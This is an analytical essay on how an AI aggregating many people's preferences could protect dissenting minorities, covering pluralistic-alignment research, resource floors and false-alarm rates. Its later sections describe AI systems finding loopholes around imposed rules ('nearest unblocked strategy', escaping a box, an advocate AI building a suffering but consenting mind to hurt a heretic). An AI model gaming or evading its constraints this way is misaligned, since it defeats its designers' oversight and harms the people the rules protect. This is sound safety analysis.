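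Koster and colleagues acknowledge that their method could lead to a "tyranny of the majority" by favouring a majority over a minority. They consider this less of a problem in their game, where the disadvantaged outnumber the advantaged. They suggest changing the AI's training objective to protect minorities, as laws often do, but they did not test such a minority protection rule.

### Training one model on many people's preferences

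Developers who train a language model on pooled preferences usually aim for a single standard of what people like. *Proportionality in Ranking Compression* (2026) warns that this can marginalise minority views and cause "preference collapse", in which the model's answers become extremely uniform. The field of pluralistic alignment tries to preserve the differences between people's preferences.

Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, explain how a narrow majority can determine every answer a model gives. Suppose 51% of people prefer answer A and 49% prefer answer B. Basic reinforcement learning from human feedback gives A a slightly higher score and then trains the model to maximize its score, so the model always answers A. Methods based on the maximal lottery have the same result.

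The paper proposes giving each group's favourite answer with a probability close to the group's share of the population. It measures success by dividing each favourite's probability by that share and taking the lowest result. A score of 1 is perfectly proportional, and 0 means that some group's favourite never appears.

The training data usually contain comparisons between pairs of answers rather than people's first choices, and very different populations can produce the same comparisons. But the comparisons limit how many people can have each answer as their favourite. If only 30% of people prefer A to its strongest rival, at most 30% can have A as their favourite. The method calculates this limit for every answer and makes each answer's probability proportional to its limit.

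Kim and colleagues first tried this on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. Standard training produced recommendations that people preferred to a randomly chosen film 78% of the time, but its proportionality score was 0. The proportional method scored 0.49, and people preferred its recommendations to a random film 60% of the time. Designers can adjust the method to get results in between, but they can't fully achieve both goals. Kim and colleagues prove that no rule can always pick the option that wins every one-on-one vote and also guarantee every group some proportional influence.

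They then trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small language model, on the favourite colours of 1,000 simulated people. With direct preference optimisation, a common training method, the proportionality score was 0 to four decimal places. The new method raised it to only 0.09, so at least one group's favourite colour appeared less than a tenth as often as it should have. On a larger dataset, with GPT-4.1 judging the answers, the score rose from 0.38 to 0.50 for preferences about style, but only from 0.13 to 0.14 for those about expertise. The paper calls these results initial evidence.

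Proportional probabilities make sense for a chatbot that answers millions of questions, because a group with 49% of the answers has a real share of the output. They make much less sense for an AI that divides the 100 units once, because a single draw would decide the whole division, as under the random-dictator baseline, and the trolls might win that draw. To protect dissenters, an AI would have to divide the resources themselves proportionally, as a division in the core does, rather than the chances of controlling them.

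Proportional totals can also hide bad treatment. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a model can match the overall spread of opinion while systematically misrepresenting particular groups. For example, a model might express a sect's views in proportion to the sect's size but base its version of those views on stereotypes.

### Serving the worst-off group

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier remedy, which focuses on whichever group the model serves worst. The paper proves that a model trained with a single reward must serve a group less well than a model trained for that group alone could. The minimum shortfall grows as the group's preferences become more distinctive. It also grows as the group shrinks, but it less than doubles when the group goes from 49% of the population to 1%, if only its size changes.

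To test the effect of size, they used GPT-4 to simulate two groups of people with different preferences and trained a single reward model on both. The table shows how often the reward model correctly predicted which of two answers each group would prefer.

| Majority to minority | Correct for the majority | Correct for the minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 67% | 70% |
| 2 to 1 | 73% | 49% |
| 6 to 1 | 72% | 45% |
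| 10 to 1 | 72% | 42% |

Guessing would be right half the time, so a majority only twice as large was enough to make the predictions useless to the minority.

The remedy sorts people into groups by their preferences, learns a separate reward for each group, and repeatedly trains the language model to please whichever group is currently worst off. In one test on Tulu2-7B, a 2023 language model, the minority's win rate against the original model was 60%, compared with 45% after ordinary training on data that favored the majority ten to one. The majority's win rate was 57.5%, compared with 55% after ordinary training. GPT-4 judged only 50 test questions, so the majority's small gain may be due to chance.

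A language model can sometimes please both groups at once. In another of the paper's experiments, 80% of the simulated preferences favoured positive film reviews and 20% favoured short ones. Ordinary training of the much older GPT-2 produced positive reviews that were too long, while the remedy produced reviews that were both positive and short. But the 51 and the 49 can't both get what they want from a fixed stock. If the AI measured each person's welfare in units, this rule would choose E, and each of the 51 would get 0.96 of a unit less than under T.

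The rule also raises the problem of Bob, who rates every option but his favourite as worthless. If the AI took his ratings at face value, he could be the worst-off person under every other option, and the AI would try to please him first. Grouping Bob with other people might limit his influence, but grouping could equally hide a real victim. In the Tulu2 experiments, the researchers set the number of groups at two. A small third group would have been absorbed into one of them, and its members could have suffered without lowering either group's score by much.

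Minorities also change over time. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) proposes updating a model as society's values shift. Developers would learn a small set of basic preferences once and later adjust only how much weight each person gives them. This takes few resources, but a new minority might want something that no combination of the old preferences can express.

### Helping a divided group to agree

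Some AI systems help people find a position they can share, which is closer to Yudkowsky's hope that people would grow up "farther together". Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) examine one such system, the Habermas Machine, in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* They point out that its designers could amplify minority voices by changing its voting rule.

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) introduced the system in experiments with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom.

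1. Each member of a small group, usually of five, privately writes an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. One language model drafts many possible group statements, and a second predicts how each member would rank them.
3. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and selects the best drafts. The members rank these themselves to choose a winner.
4. The members criticise the winning statement, and the system uses their criticisms to produce a revised one in the same way.

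Participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. To see how the system treated dissenters, the researchers used another language model to place each opinion and statement on a scale from agreement to disagreement. Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average, and their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements. After the criticisms, the weight rose to 0.36, so minorities had slightly more influence on the final wording than their share of the group.

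The participants' own opinions, however, tended to move toward the majority. The majority grew in 29% to 32% of the discussions that began with a disagreement, while the minority grew in 20% to 26%. In one set of groups, the proportion with everyone on the same side rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. A statement can therefore give dissenters extra weight even as their number falls.

It is unclear why people moved. They wrote in private and never met, so face-to-face pressure can't explain it. Groups that only read each other's opinions, without a mediator, became no more united. Groups that saw more statements leaning towards the majority did not move further towards it. The majority may have had better arguments, or a well-written compromise may have made its position easier to accept. The reason matters for CEV, because a rule that protected only the dissenters left after extrapolation would not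 help people whom the process had worn down.

The system also depends on predicting people accurately, since the second model's predictions serve as their votes. Tessler and colleagues warn in the 2026 paper that these predictions may be wrong for people from underrepresented groups or those who don't write in standard English. Such a person's vote would count equally but might go to the wrong statement. They suggest letting people see and correct the predictions. Correction would be harder under CEV, because a person might not recognise her own extrapolated wishes even if the AI had them right.

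The experiments tested only small groups. For 1,000 people, the 2026 paper suggests seating them at 100 tables of ten and having the system combine the tables' statements in stages. What happens to a minority could then depend on who sits where. If 300 dissenters sat three to a table and each table passed on only its majority's view, their position would be dropped in the first round. If they filled 30 tables instead, those tables would pass it on.

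*Habermolt* (2026) describes a system in which AI representatives deliberate for people who lack the time to do so. They resemble the delegates in a parliamentary version of CEV, but they act for people as they are now. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports an objection by Volpe to making agreement the goal of such systems. Volpe argues that Habermas himself did not think deliberation should aim at consensus. If people judge a system by how much agreement it produces, lasting dissent may count as a failure even when the dissenters have good reasons.

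A designer who wants a floor for dissenters can therefore point out that people tend to like one when they don't know whether they will need it. She can't claim that the 51 would still want it after extrapolation, when they would know they didn't need it. But she has good evidence that the combining rule matters. With the same 1,297 film rankings, one rule gave some groups no influence, while another gave every group at least half its proportional share, or very nearly.

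## What would it take to build such a rule into the procedure?

Replacing the combining rule is one way to protect dissenters. A designer could also keep a rule that serves the majority and limit what the AI may do to anyone while following it. The AI would then choose the option x that solves this problem:

maximise W(x), subject to uᵢ(x) ≥ bᵢ for every person i

W(x) is a score for how well option x satisfies the combined volition. uᵢ(x) measures how well person i does under x, and bᵢ is her floor, the least she must get. The AI discards every option that leaves anyone below her floor, then takes the highest-scoring option that remains.

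In the example with 100 units, suppose W counts only the units that go to the 51, and everyone has the same floor, b. The AI gives each of the 49 exactly b, because anything more would lower the score. The 51 share the rest, so each gets (100 − 49b) ÷ 51.

| Floor | Each of the 49 gets | Each of the 51 gets |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.96 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.77 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.48 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.10 |
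| 1 | 1 | 1 |

A floor of 0 gives T, and a floor of 1 forces the equal division, E. Any higher floor is impossible, because 100 people with more than 1 unit each would need more than 100 units.

An AI that adds up utilities protects a minority less as the minority shrinks. A floor protects a lone dissenter as firmly as it protects 49 people, and the majority gives up much less to provide it. With a floor of 1, each of the 51 gives up about 0.96 of a unit, but if 99 people faced one dissenter, each would give up only 0.01.

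### What the formula leaves open

| Part of the rule | What the designers must decide |
|---|---|
| i | Who counts, and whether groups have floors as well as persons |
| uᵢ | How the AI measures harm, and by whose values |
| bᵢ | How high the floor is, and what baseline it depends on |
| ≥ | Whether a large enough gain for others can outweigh the floor |
| No x qualifies | What the AI does instead |
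| The whole rule | Who may amend it |

In *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, Baum (2024) argues that designers have to decide for themselves who counts, how to measure what those people value and how to combine the results. They can't ask society, because its answer would depend on the same decisions.

The designers might hope to leave the decisions to someone wiser. In *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, Cederborg considers letting an extrapolated person choose how to combine everyone's wishes. He argues that intelligence wouldn't guarantee a safe choice, because the task has many valid answers and some are terrible for individuals. A corrigible AI, one that lets people correct it, might warn the designers about consequences they would dislike. But the designers would first have to define corrigibility, and if they got that wrong,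 they might not be able to try again.

A protection rule has to specify who gets a floor. Yampolskiy (2019) mentions suggestions that CEV should include future people, potential people and non-human animals. Each addition lowers the highest floor that everyone can be guaranteed. If 200 beings share 100 units, the floor can be at most 0.5 units each. The beings who get a floor don't have to be the ones whose wishes determine W. A designer could give infants a floor without relying on their extrapolated volitions, which would protect an infant whose volition was too simple to dissent.

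**Persons or groups.** Floors for individuals can fail to protect things that people can have only as a group. Suppose the 49 have their own language, and a school that would keep it alive needs 10 units. A floor of 0.2 each gives them 9.8 units, which is too little even if everyone contributes. A floor of 10 units for the group would be enough for the school, but the group's leaders could keep the units for themselves. The designers would also need a principle for choosing which groups have floors, since 100 people can form about 10³⁰ different groups.

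**Measuring harm.** Counting units is simple but ignores differences in need. If ten of the 100 people were ill and needed three units to live as well as others do on one, the highest standard of living the AI could guarantee everyone would be what a healthy person gets from 0.83 of a unit (100 ÷ 120). It also doesn't prevent cruelty. With a floor of 0.5, the AI could give the 49 their half units and still spend 5 units on hurting them, so the designers would need a separate limit on direct harm.

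The AI could instead measure how satisfied each person is, judged by her own values. But poor people may adapt to poverty by wanting less, a problem that Baum mentions, and the AI would then owe them less. It could also owe fanatics more, because someone who thinks any AI that spares heretics is a disaster would be below his floor unless the AI punished heretics.

The guaranteed minimum can be the same for everyone or depend on what each person already has. If nobody may end up with less than they own now, the AI can always satisfy the rule by changing nothing, but the rule protects existing inequality, as a veto would.

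A designer could replace the absolute floor with a penalty for each unit by which people fall short of it. Suppose the floor is 1 and the AI subtracts 1.5 points from W for each missing unit. Moving a unit from the 49 to the 51 gains 1 point and loses 1.5, so the AI chooses E. But if the 51 wanted resources more intensely and each unit they received was worth 2 points, the AI would choose T. Because gains to some people can outweigh the penalty, this rule requires a common scale for comparing people's gains and losses, unlike an absolute floor measured in units.

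An absolute floor can be wasteful, though. It would forbid a project that doubled everyone else's share but left one person with 0.99 of a unit, unless the AI could make up the missing hundredth. The AI could usually make up a loss of resources, but perhaps not the loss of a sacred place or a friend. The designers might therefore make the floor absolute only for a few serious harms.

**Amendment.** If the 51 are allowed to lower the floor to 0, they can have T. They could get the same result without changing the floor by deciding that the 49 no longer count, or that a unit is now a much smaller quantity. A rule against changing the floor would also have to protect the definitions of who counts and what a unit is.

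### When no option satisfies the rule

Suppose the rule guarantees everyone at least 1 unit, but a disaster leaves only 80 units. The AI could shut down, which would leave the units to whoever could seize them. It could also follow the rule as closely as possible, which can be defined in several ways. The table shows what each definition would mean if the AI served the 51 whenever it still had a choice.

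| The AI minimises | Each of the 51 gets | The 49 get |
|---|---|---|
| The largest shortfall of any one person | 0.8 | 0.8 each |
| The total shortfall | 1 | 0.59 each |
| The number of people below the floor | 1 | 1 each for 29 people, nothing for 20 |

A clause the designers never expected to use could therefore decide whether 20 people are left with nothing. It could also give the majority a reason to create a shortage or report one. A designer who wanted to remove that temptation would choose the first method, under which the 51 lose as much as the 49.

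### Eight thousand false alarms

Even a well-written rule depends on the AI's judgment about who would be harmed. Suppose the AI checks every option for eight billion people and wrongly reports harm for one person in a million. Each harmless option would produce about 8,000 false alarms. If one alarm were enough to block an option, the AI could do almost nothing. It would need an error rate of about one in 11.5 billion to have even a 50% chance of approving a harmless option.

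A designer could instead block only options that produce more than 9,000 alarms. If the errors were independent, chance alone would almost never produce that many. But an option that really harmed 500 people, such as one that destroyed a small tribe, would produce only about 8,500 alarms, so it would go ahead.

The errors probably wouldn't be independent, because an AI that misunderstood one member of an unfamiliar culture would probably misunderstand the others too. It might then report thousands of harms that didn't exist, or miss a real harm to the entire group.

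An alarm could also lead to a second check rather than an immediate veto. If the second check had the same error rate but made its mistakes for different reasons, the expected number of false alarms per option would fall from 8,000 to 0.008. But the procedure would miss slightly more victims. If each check missed 1% of them, the two together would miss about 2%.

Acting on some false alarms takes few resources. If the AI suspects that people are short of resources, it can give them more. If the stock holds one unit per person, giving an extra unit to 8,000 people by mistake would use only a millionth of it. This doesn't work for harms that resources can't repair.

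Missed victims become a much bigger problem when the AI searches through many options. Suppose 1,000 harmful options would each serve the majority better than any harmless one, and the AI has a 99% chance of recognising the harm in each. If its mistakes are independent, the chance that it misses at least one is over 99.99%. It would then choose a harmful option, because any it missed would score higher than every harmless one.

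### Changing the people instead of the rule

People who can't change the rule may try to change its inputs. Baum calls this manipulation, which he defines broadly as any action that alters society's combined values in the actor's favour. Designers can do it by counting only their allies, asking loaded questions or dividing people into districts that favour one side. Outsiders could hack the AI or pressure its designers.

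In Baum's most extreme example, one country invests in AI and another in weapons. The first country builds an AI that follows the values of every living human. The second country kills everyone in the first, so the AI follows the values of the people who are left. A miscalculated attack could also be catastrophic for the attackers, for instance by causing a nuclear winter.

An equal floor could add a financial motive for the 51 to kill the 49. With a floor of 1, the 51 can't take anything from the 49 while the 49 are alive. But if the 51 killed them before the AI counted the population, they could divide the 100 units among themselves and get 1.96 each, as under T.

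A designer could reduce this incentive by fixing the list of people at a date before anyone could profit from changing it, and by passing a dead person's share to heirs that person would have chosen. But a list fixed at any date in the present would still reflect the results of past killings. Baum points out that Indigenous peoples' values would have much more weight today if not for genocide. He says these values include greater concern for nonhumans and future generations, and that ignoring this history would amount to "might makes right."

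Creating loyal copies would distort the result too, and Baum warns that artificial minds could be easy to mass-produce. Under an equal floor, the copies could push the combined floors above the available stock and trigger the shortage rules. A fixed list of protected people prevents this, but it leaves any new person unprotected.

Changing what people want is subtler than changing who they are. If the floor depends on satisfaction, the 51 could re-educate the 49 until half a unit made them content. Each of the 51 would then get 1.48 units, and the AI would report that everyone had reached the floor. Baum suggests that CEV may be less exposed to this kind of manipulation because it doesn't simply accept people's current values, although it may be open to other kinds. CEV would help here only if extrapolation could undo the re-education.

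The designers can't simply forbid people to influence each other's values, since teaching and honest argument do that too. Baum argues that they need a separate ethical standard to tell good influence from bad. For example, they could build an AI that mainly maximises total happiness but lets society decide when doing so would reduce that total only slightly. This standard would protect a very small minority poorly because it adds up happiness across people. A guaranteed minimum for each person would protect such a minority better, provided that the designers also protected the list of people and the measurements.

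### Could the AI get around the rule?

An AI restrained by a floor would score higher without it, so it has a reason to look for gaps. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* describes what may happen when designers close such gaps one at a time. In its example, an AI that is supposed to make people happy plans to give them heroin. When the programmers forbid this, it turns to cocaine, and when they forbid the known drugs, it considers inventing a new one. Later it plans to pay humans to administer heroin, then to advertise heroin so that people take it voluntarily. Each ban removes one option but leaves the AI's reason for choosing it, so the AI moves to a similar option that is still allowed.

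According to the article, this problem would arise when an AI chooses actions for their consequences, has more options than anyone could describe, and lacks a complete account of what people value. It wouldn't arise in noughts and crosses, where a programmer can check every square. An AI dividing resources among billions of people would probably meet all three conditions.

If the rule defined a unit of resources as a quantity of matter, the AI could give barren rock to the minority of 49 and keep the fertile land for the majority of 51. The designers could add fertility to the definition, but the AI might then give the minority fertile land that was inaccessible. It would be better to have the AI divide the resources into 100 lots and let the minority choose first. The AI would then gain nothing by making some lots worthless, because the majority would be left with them.

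A commenter on the article expects reasonable designers to mostly avoid AIs that maximise one thing and rely on makeshift penalties to prevent bad results, because that approach looks doomed. If he is right, the problem is less worrying for AI in general, but his argument is a serious objection to protecting dissenters by adding a floor to a score that serves only the majority.

*Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* discusses an alternative in which an AI learns a broader restriction from specific ones. An AI forbidden to ban a sect's prayers, festivals or books might infer that it should leave the sect's religious life alone. According to Arbital, examples chosen by humans probably could not cover everything that matters. Coverage would probably be worst for minorities the designers knew little about.

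### A mind designed to consent

Cederborg applies a similar argument to ELYSIUM, Roko's plan for separate utopias. In his example, Bob's AI advocate aims to punish Steve, a heretic, but must obey ELYSIUM's rules against unwanted torture and against creating minds that don't enthusiastically consent.

Bob's advocate therefore designs a mind that Steve would regard as a version of himself. This mind consents because it believes it has a duty to exist. It suffers because of its own makeup, even though nobody tortures it. The advocate has followed the rules and still hurt Steve through something he cares about.

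The designers could forbid this trick once they knew about it. But Cederborg argues more broadly that an AI more capable than the designers would find other tricks they couldn't anticipate. He compares this to locking an AI in a box, where closing every gap that humans can find isn't enough if the AI is trying to get out and can find more.

Roko replied that this is a problem only if the advocates are vastly more powerful than the AIs enforcing the rules, and he saw no reason to expect that. Cederborg answered that he had already assumed perfect enforcement. Bob's advocate broke no rule, so a more powerful enforcer would have nothing to punish. An enforcer that followed the purpose of the rules could do more, but someone would have to define that purpose.

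Roko also suggested that AIs could help people negotiate the rules when they set up ELYSIUM. This is a stronger reply, because Steve would then have an AI as capable as Bob's looking for loopholes. Cederborg objected that a negotiation needs a baseline, and that even a reasonable-sounding baseline can favour people who want to hurt others, as the random-dictator baseline does.

Roko also suggested using the cosmic block to keep Bob's advocate from knowing that Steve existed. He acknowledged that the advocate might still create someone similar and mistreat her in a way the rules allowed.

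Cederborg doubted that an advocate would stay ignorant of Steve. Steve would have influenced his relatives, colleagues and friends, and the advocate could learn about him from those traces or from negotiations with other advocates. The advocate would still want to punish any heretics it found, so it would try to overcome its ignorance. The advocates also couldn't negotiate the secrecy rules themselves without learning whom the rules were supposed to hide.

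### Boundaries around people

Some researchers want to protect a boundary, or membrane, around each person rather than list forbidden acts. Critch defines a boundary as an approximate causal separation between regions of physical or abstract space (quoted in Lakin 2024, *Boundaries / Membranes*). His examples include a person's skin, a fence around a family's yard and a firewall around a computer network. *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”* suggests that keeping people safe might largely consist of preserving their membranes, including the mind's ability to resist manipulation.

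This approach has an advantage over measuring people's satisfaction because it doesn't depend on what they want. Bob's anger about unpunished heretics wouldn't matter if the AI left his own membrane intact. But it does little to prevent T, since the AI could withhold all 100 units from the 49 without touching any of those people. To prevent T, each person's membrane would have to include 1 unit of the stock, which amounts to a floor of 1.

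Cederborg argues in *A necessary Membrane formalism feature* that an AI could hurt Steve without crossing his membrane. For example, it could create minds that he would care about and hurt them without telling him. Nothing Steve did or experienced would change.

Cederborg wants each person's membrane to cover the AI's decision about which preferences concerning that person to adopt. This is close to the influence that would let Dave remain someone who likes to crack his knuckles. Extending each membrane to everything its owner cares about wouldn't solve the problem, because Steve might want the AI to treat a historical monument one way while someone else wanted the opposite, and the AI couldn't respect both membranes.

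He considers this feature necessary for a powerful AI that acts on its own, takes its goals from billions of people and follows the same rules for each of them. But it isn't enough to make an AI safe. He makes the same point with Gregg, who wants the AI to hurt most of humanity as much as possible. Gregg would reject any acceptable AI, but he would also reject one that hurt everyone, because it would hurt people he doesn't consider heretics. A necessary feature is useful mainly for ruling out designs that clearly lack it.

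One reader responded that he would rather prevent such an AI from being built than try to limit the harm afterwards. He preferred powerful AIs that serve as tools for a democratic world government with few rules. Elsewhere, Cederborg argued that a more limited AI may only postpone the problem, since people could still build an autonomous one later.

### Limits on actions and limits on aims

Cederborg's proposal restricts which goals an AI may adopt, whereas a floor restricts its actions. An AI that never adopts the goal of hurting Steve won't search for ways around the rules that protect him, so the designers don't have to predict every method that a more capable AI might find.

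The designers would still have to define which wishes are about Steve. Someone who wanted to hurt him could ask the AI to punish heretics in general. This is a loophole too, but the designers would face it before the AI adopted the wish and started working towards it. On the other hand, people can check whether each of the 49 received a unit more easily than they can check an AI's goals.

Limiting hostile aims also does little about greed, because T doesn't require any wish about the 49. Changing W, the score the AI aims to maximize in the formula, may address this. If W counts only what the 51 receive, every unit the AI diverts to them from the 49 raises its score by 1. With a floor of 1 unit per person, the AI could gain 49 units by getting around the rule.

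If W is instead the product of everyone's utilities, and people care only about their own resources, the AI chooses E even without a floor. Adding a floor of 1 doesn't change its choice, so the AI has no reason to evade the floor. This no longer holds if W includes hostile wishes, because a lone dissenter can then lose most of her share even if the others dislike her only mildly. A floor of 1 would protect her, but the AI could raise its score by evading it.

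A designer could therefore leave hostile wishes out of W, choose a score that already favours a nearly equal division, and keep the floor in case the score is wrong. The AI would then have a reason to get around the floor only if the designers had got the score wrong.
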